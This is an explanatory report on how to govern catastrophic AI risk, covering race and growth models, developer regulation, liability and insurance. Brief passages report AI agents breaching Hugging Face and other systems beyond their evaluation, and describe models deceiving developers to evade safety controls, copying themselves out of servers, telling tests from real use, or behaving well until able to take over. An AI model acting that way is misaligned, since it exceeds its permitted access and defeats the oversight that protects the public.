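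The result depends on how quickly each firm can detect that the other has stopped and on how much they trust each other. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival is a type that never stops, this happens in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is faster still, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again.

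In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart, and safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 4% a year and that safety can advance half as fast as capabilities. Both firms then earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the effective risk of disaster from racing is at least 2% a year. This alone does not guarantee that they will coordinate on keeping pace.

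This threshold is based only on profits, so it does not show how much risk the public should accept. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down more readily. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, but firms in this model cannot speed up that progress. Pacing becomes harder if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

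The race models thus give different results on transparency partly because they cover different kinds of it. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A policy of disclosing capabilities would provide both kinds of information, and none of these results shows which would have the larger effect.

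There is a little evidence about which game the companies think they are in. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma. But the question was hypothetical, and chief executives have good reasons to sound responsible in public.

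### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In race models, competition pushes people to take more risk than they would like. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves out competition and asks how much risk a society should want to take if AI could also make it much richer. The numbers below come from his 2023 working paper.

In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to use it. The best time to stop depends on the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of around $40,000. Society should continue as long as the yearly risk multiplied by this ratio is below the growth rate. With a risk of 1% and growth of 10%, it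 should continue until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

People value life more as they get richer, but how quickly depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. This takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction, a risk that is optimal to accept in the model.

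At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, and the ratio reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%. Society then stops using the AI, after four and a half years and a cumulative 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in the model is not to use the AI at all, for every value of γ that Jones considers, because six times 2% is more than 10%.

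In a second version, the risk comes only once, when AI is adopted, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. He also considers a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite, and an AI that halves the ordinary death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
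|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because people are already close to the ceiling on utility. Longer lives make a much larger difference, because they do not run into that ceiling and are measured in the same unit as extinction, years of life. The effect of giving the future more weight therefore depends on whether AI lengthens lives. In the singularity case at γ = 2, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

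The result thus depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. Economists have a large literature on that shape, and they have evidence on the value of life. But Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from 40 years of use to none. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and on that view the acceptable risks would be lower.

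In Jones's model, society cannot wait for the risk to fall, although he says waiting might be best. In a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind the results on pauses had an error and had missed the best overall solution. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values. Formal models have the advantage that researchers can find and fix such mistakes without arguing about the assumptions.

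### How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and considers how much to spend on making it safer. When American agencies assess safety rules, they use a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so this equals roughly 14 months of the country's output. The estimate counts only people alive today, and including future generations would raise it.

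Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that societies will accept large economic losses to avoid a risk of death, at least when people are already dying.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but the best budget also depends on how much of the risk spending can remove. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In the March 2025 draft, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because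 the risk was very low or spending reduced it too little.

The baseline budget of 15.8% of GDP for ten years is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 figure. By that figure, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person, but the budget costs about $134,000 a person. The draft values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but recommends spending 158% of a year's GDP to remove two thirds of it. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income and spending in ten-year periods, without converting one into the other. With matching units, the baseline budget would fall to zero, because spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk by an amount worth only about $25,000 a person.

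The simpler argument holds only if the money is more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs about $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile if it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% risk or about a sixtieth of a 5% risk. Nobody has good data on what such a sum would achieve. In the United States it would be nearly $300 billion a year, while McAleese estimates that only about 1,100 people worked on AI safety and governance in 2025. The first few billion might do much more good than the last, so evidence from today's small projects would not show what the full budget would achieve. The size of the risk is also disputed, but even a larger risk would not justify spending that did nothing to reduce it.

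### How fast should an economy adopt a risky technology?

Jones models the economy as a single unit. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide it into many sectors, which can switch to a new technology at different times. The new technology grows faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The harm also grows with the power of the technology.

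Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least harm and to speed up adoption later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

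If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement leads the first sectors to adopt it sooner, after about nine years instead of 18 by the paper's formula. But it delays full adoption, because the possible harm also grows faster and the most exposed sectors have to wait longer. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

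The surprising result depends on large damages. If the harm in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, then when the technology improves faster, adoption should be faster too, though still gradual. The result also depends on irreversibility, because a society that could always switch back would have much less reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, early trials in a few sectors become more attractive.

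Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm, and they may adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a social media platform that profits from disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on use can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected harm that the firm ignores. A uniform tax delays adoption everywhere but cannot change the order. The alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under their assumptions, some version of the sandbox always improves on no regulation, but a regulator would need to know roughly where the harm is likely to be greatest.

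The growth rates in the example come from published forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at double the median answer in a survey of AI experts, to include harms short of extinction. They call the uncertainty about such parameters huge, so the 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

The model is also about the use of a technology across the economy, but some routes to catastrophe begin before then. The agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI, so a rule that kept AI out of hospitals or power stations for 20 years would not have stopped them.

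## What rules for AI developers does the research propose?

The race and growth models give reasons to regulate AI developers, but they don't specify what a developer should have to do. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave a detailed early answer. It starts from three problems: a model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer neither expected nor noticed, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse once many people can use the model, and capabilities spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though the result probably fell short of the original.

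Rules for the sectors that use AI would come too late for these problems, so Anderljung and colleagues propose rules for developers.

### Standards, information and enforcement

Carvão, Adler and colleagues explain in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that the usual reasons for regulation include coordination failures, gaps in information and harm to third parties. The 2023 proposal has a part for each of these problems.

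Safety standards mainly address a coordination problem. A developer that spends months on tests falls behind rivals that don't, and in 2023 nobody had agreed on what careful development involved. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies try out practices together with academics and civil society, and that the best of these become national and international standards and eventually law. Under their initial list, developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is, let outside experts examine it, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment if new information appears after release.

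Registration and reporting address regulators' lack of information. Regulators know little about how a model was trained and tested beyond what its developer chooses to publish. Disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection could all narrow this gap. The information collected would also be a new target for thieves, so the paper advises regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to limit who sees it.

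Enforcement addresses harms to third parties, which Dafoe describes as negative externalities. Anderljung and colleagues expect voluntary certification to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could investigate developers, fine them, name them publicly or bar them from the market. It would act only after a violation, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that it meets the standards before it goes ahead. They reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and only if other approaches look inadequate.

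It also sets conditions for strict enforcement. The tests and standards have to exist first, and the regulator needs its own experts. Otherwise the regulator will depend on the companies to understand the technology, and may come to serve their interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that such capture is the predictable result of regulation, because a few firms care far more about the rules than the public does. Anderljung and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as a waiting period before regulators can take industry jobs, but they accept that even competent regulation can strengthen the largest companies.

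### How the main instruments work

Most of the other instruments build on the safety framework. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. To write one, a developer chooses which risks to cover, usually cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works out how a model could contribute to such harm and sets the capability level at which the danger would become serious. It then tests its models against that level and promises safeguards, such as restricted access or a delayed release, if a model reaches it.

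The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. The same update found that many frameworks do not connect capability levels to any measured amount of harm. They also differ in how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the last resort differs too, with some frameworks calling for a pause in development and others for deleting the model's weights. A company can also make its promises conditional. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer has passed the same threshold without them. This keeps a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also lets one developer's carelessness reduce safety at another, much as in the race models.

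Capability tests supply the evidence for these decisions. Testers define a harmful task and try to get the model to perform it, often with the help of expert attackers ("red-teamers"). They should then compare the result with what people could already do without the model, because a recipe that anyone can find in a library adds little risk. A success shows that the model can perform the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right approach, or somebody may later add tools that make the model more capable. A failure is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can distinguish a test from real use.

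A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue in writing, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest version for AI, the developer argues that the model cannot do serious harm and cites tests in which it failed at dangerous tasks. Once a model can do those tasks, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model can be trusted, which are both much harder to support. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where it has not always prevented accidents. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated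 the work as paperwork. An AI developer eager to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

Outside audits are supposed to catch such mistakes. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own framework or judge whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could still pass the first kind of audit. For either kind, *Frontier AI Regulation* says auditors need expertise, close access to the model, and enough time and money, since a shallow audit gives false assurance. The developer normally pays the auditor, a conflict of interest familiar from financial accounting. Auditors also lack agreed standards. TechNet, an industry group, objected that an Illinois bill would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

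Incident reports cover problems that the tests and audits miss. The developer notices a problem, decides whether it meets the legal definition of an incident and informs an agency by a deadline. The agency can then warn others and look for patterns. This fails if the developer doesn't notice the problem, if the agency lacks the staff to respond, or if the definition is too narrow. Under California's law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt. An event like the breach of Hugging Face by agents under evaluation might not qualify unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

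Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of these instruments and depends least on the company's goodwill. California requires developers to set up an internal channel for reporting safety concerns and to tell employees about their rights. It also bans retaliation and lets whistleblowers sue. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who sees something alarming may not be covered.

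### What legislators adopted

California's SB 1047 was the strongest proposal to reach a governor's desk. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that run computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, outside testing and whistleblower protection. A lighter law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some model releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final text is much closer to California's law.

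*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. The table shows the main instruments in force or under discussion.

| Instrument | Main duties for developers | Enforcement | Status |
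|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; protect whistleblowers | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | Attorney general; civil penalties | Law since December 2025 |
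| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, with reports in 72 or 24 hours, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general; up to $3 million per violation | Law since July 2026; most duties begin in January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce risks; use outside evaluators, with exceptions; report incidents within 2 to 15 days | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties are binding | Complete; the Act's duties date from August 2025 |
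| Great American AI Act | Similar to SB 53, plus regular audits by licensed auditors | Discussion draft could not force a company to follow the auditor's advice | Discussion draft in June 2026; still a proposal in August |
| Executive Order 14409 | Give the US government access to models up to 30 days before release | Formally voluntary, under pressure from the government | In effect since June 2026; the detailed framework is secret |

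The heaviest duties in the three state laws apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights. The three states have about 20% of the US population, but lawmakers estimate that they account for about 40% of the country's AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A company that wants to sell there may find it simplest to follow the same rules everywhere.

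The state laws are closer to the 2023 proposal on information than on standards. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly before SB 53 passed, the bill would set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and they are then legally bound to do what they said. A company that promises less therefore has less to comply with, which could discourage companies from making ambitious promises.

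SB 53's defenders see the flexibility as a strength. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, warns that early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones may leave society exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that better rules will need. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law relies on trust in companies without any systematic way of verifying what they do, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These views can be reconciled, since a law can be a sensible first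 step for one state and still be a poor final rule for the whole country. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation.

Audits have been the most contested requirement. Legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, and New York dropped them from RAISE after fierce opposition. Under both laws, a developer now only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept a yearly audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that it passed the state's House 110 to 0. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that the audit requirement does not begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows whether there will be enough competent auditors.

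In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice have to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Industry said this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could matter a lot because suitable experts are scarce.

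The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also have auditors judge whether the developer's measures are adequate and recommend improvements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an aide to Trahan said that the final bill would require companies to do what the auditor considers necessary, which would bring it close to a licensing regime run by private firms. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. Supporters of this exchange think federal capacity is urgently needed. Opponents fear that states would lose the power to strengthen their rules while Congress does nothing. House Democrats signalled strong opposition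 in June, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

### Licensing without a licensing law

No American law requires a licence to release a frontier model, but the federal government began to control releases in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

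The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists the terms: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before opening it to everyone.

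Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare*. It has almost nothing in common with the system researchers had proposed except the power to stop a release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards set first, wide consultation, and permission for any developer that met the requirements. As of October 2026, the framework was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Heath (2026) had warned in June, in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

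Such a review need not be secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them even when the government's own tests were classified. A public threshold for AI could similarly name the capabilities that trigger a review. The legal study in the first section concluded that an approval scheme would survive a constitutional challenge, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech and recommends building safeguards for speech into any licence for them.

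The Fable 5 case provides some evidence on whether licensing is feasible. The government halted a leading model within hours, which suggests it can act quickly at least when the developer is American and cooperates. But the government published no criteria or test results, so the case provides little evidence on whether regulators can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, which is the harder problem.

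### Early evidence on compliance

It is too early to know whether the new laws work. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said so in February 2026, when the law was a month old, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The first official figures should come in 2027. From January of that year, two California offices must publish yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The reports will combine and anonymise the data, so readers may learn how many incidents happened but not which developer had them.

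Evidence on the older voluntary promises is not encouraging. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A separate tracker graded companies on their commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Advocacy groups produced both assessments using their own criteria, and a company may test more than it reports. The grades are also weak evidence of how companies would behave under a legal duty with fines of up to $1 million. A single fine of that size would be small for a company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so publicity may be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

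Reporting schedules leave gaps even when companies comply. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government learned of it. A quarterly summary could easily arrive too late to help in such a case.

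### What happens when prevention fails?

Mengesha argues that these rules all try to prevent a disaster but neglect what to do if prevention fails. A company's safety framework states when it will raise its own safeguards, but not what it will do in an emergency or what it will need from other companies, cloud providers and governments. If a model copied itself out of a company's servers but then failed to improve itself, it would be unclear whether this was already an emergency and who should act. The people involved might discuss these questions for the first time during the crisis.

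Mengesha calls this a coordination gap and explains it as a public goods problem. Everyone gains if a company prepares for emergencies, but the company pays for the spare capacity and gives up some freedom to decide later. Other dangerous fields have ways to coordinate. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report outbreaks, and nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying accidents so that they don't have to argue about terms during a crisis.

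The paper proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and run exercises. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act on its plan could lose a bond.

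Mengesha acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that everyone might mistake the paperwork for readiness. The evidence for the diagnosis is also indirect. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. A registry would tell companies more about each other's plans, but the threshold would remain uncertain. Still, a basic version would take few resources to try, since it needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

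### Restriction or resilience?

Some researchers would make preparation the main strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. This gives society time to adjust. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation, since harm depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so filtering emails at the receiving end is a better defence.

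Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting development partly for practical reasons. As training gets cheaper, a limit on who can build a given model becomes harder to enforce, and a government would need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce it. Such a limit would also concentrate AI in a few companies, and a flaw in one of their models could then affect everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They still support some rules for developers, such as transparency requirements, which provide better evidence that is useful whatever AI turns out to do.

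Bernardi and colleagues (2024) take a related position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can try to avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against cyberattacks, for instance, it could punish attackers, repair software flaws faster and keep backups. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to rules for developers, and Anderljung co-wrote both papers, so the two camps overlap more than the debate can suggest.

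The main objection to the resilience approach is that society cannot absorb every kind of harm. Resilience depends on surviving a harm and learning from it, as when a bank fails, regulators find out why, and the next crisis is milder. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before any defence was ready. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, caution is likewise worth much more when society cannot undo its choice. Even Mengesha, who wants far more preparation, accepts that prevention deserves priority against existential risk.

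Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that restriction has irreversible dangers of its own, including a lasting concentration of power, and that nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst cases. So the disagreement is about how likely an unrecoverable disaster is and how long a restriction can hold. The 2023 paper itself found that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one or two years. If that is still roughly true, restricting one developer mostly gains time.

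How useful it is to delay a model's release depends on the danger. Anderljung and colleagues compare a delayed release to keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems. A delay of a few months is useful in that case because engineers know how to fix software flaws once they are found. There is no comparable fix for an AI system that hides its goals, so a delay would help against loss of control only if researchers used the time to find one.

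## Can liability and insurance prevent catastrophes?

Safety rules specify in advance what a developer must do, whereas liability lets the developer decide but makes it pay for the harm it causes. This liability comes from tort law, under which people can sue whoever has injured them or damaged their property. Tort law already applies to AI companies and needs no new regulator.

Under the usual standard, negligence, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone involved takes care. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*

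Either standard can make a firm more careful if the firm expects to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and removes a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a firm that would have to pay for it saves $4 million on average by taking the precaution. But negligence law covers only precautions that a court would consider reasonable, and Weil says that these do not include deciding not to build a system. A company that used every known safety method on a model that nobody knew how to make safe might therefore owe nothing. Strict liability gives the company a reason to ask whether it should build the model at all.

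### When the damage is larger than the company

A firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $1 billion, but a firm with $100 billion in assets expects to pay only $100 million. It would therefore reject a $500 million precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would save society an expected $1 billion. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the firm has no more assets than it would under a negligence standard. Making several developers share the damages helps only somewhat, and nobody could sue after human extinction or the collapse of the courts.

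Victims also have to prove that a particular system caused the harm, even under strict liability, which removes only the need to prove carelessness. Weil expects this to be easier than for climate change, since many AI harms will be traceable to one system and one company. That is plausible for an agent that leaves records of what it did, but less so for an engineered pandemic if the attacker consulted several chatbots or used a published model that strangers had modified. Much of the evidence would also be inside the companies, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that victims "can't prove what they can't see."

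### Making firms pay before the disaster

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way around the problem that a firm cannot pay more in damages than its assets allow. Courts can sometimes award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm. Weil would use them in near-miss cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something much worse. The firm would then pay for the risk it took before a disaster could bankrupt it or stop the courts from functioning.

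In the example above, $900 million of the expected harm is missing from the firm's calculation. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court would add $9 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the firm's expected liability rises by the missing $900 million, and the firm can afford the damages. But if the chance of the smaller accident is 1%, the punitive damages have to be $90 billion, nearly everything the firm owns. At 0.1% they have to be $900 billion, which the firm could not pay, so it is judgment-proof again.

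The proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. Weil accepted this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the article, and added that no politically viable policy clearly deals with dangers that come without warning. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to take over would give no warning. However, several incidents in 2026 were roughly the kind Weil has in mind. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the software registry RubyGems that researchers traced to OpenAI agents, and attempts on government websites. Near misses may be common enough for the proposal to work for AI hacking, but these incidents are little evidence about engineered pandemics.

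A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by blocking its agents from certain websites without changing whatever led them to hack. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If the court in the example put the risk at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would rise from $9 billion to $90 billion, and one modest accident could destroy the company.

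Such errors could lead to over-deterrence, in which firms abandon projects that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that AI companies now take too much risk because others bear most of it, so the policy is meant to slow them down somewhat. But other people also receive many of the benefits of AI, and a firm that pays for all the harm without collecting all the benefits may take on too few worthwhile projects.

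The law would have to change a great deal. Punitive damages in the United States normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Courts could make both changes, but Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to. With a statute, companies would also know what to expect before the first accident. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. But Weil's approach depends on near misses, which is a reason to favour regulation, since a safety rule can apply to a danger that gives no warning.

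### What nuclear power suggests about insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. This would protect the public from executives who underrate the risk, because they would have to pay a premium now for harm that might only come later. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that such executives are likely to run the leading companies, since the people who worry least about the risk move fastest.

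The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors without protection from enormous claims. Operators bought the available private insurance, at first $60 million per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act capped an operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the system as strict liability combined with private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop.

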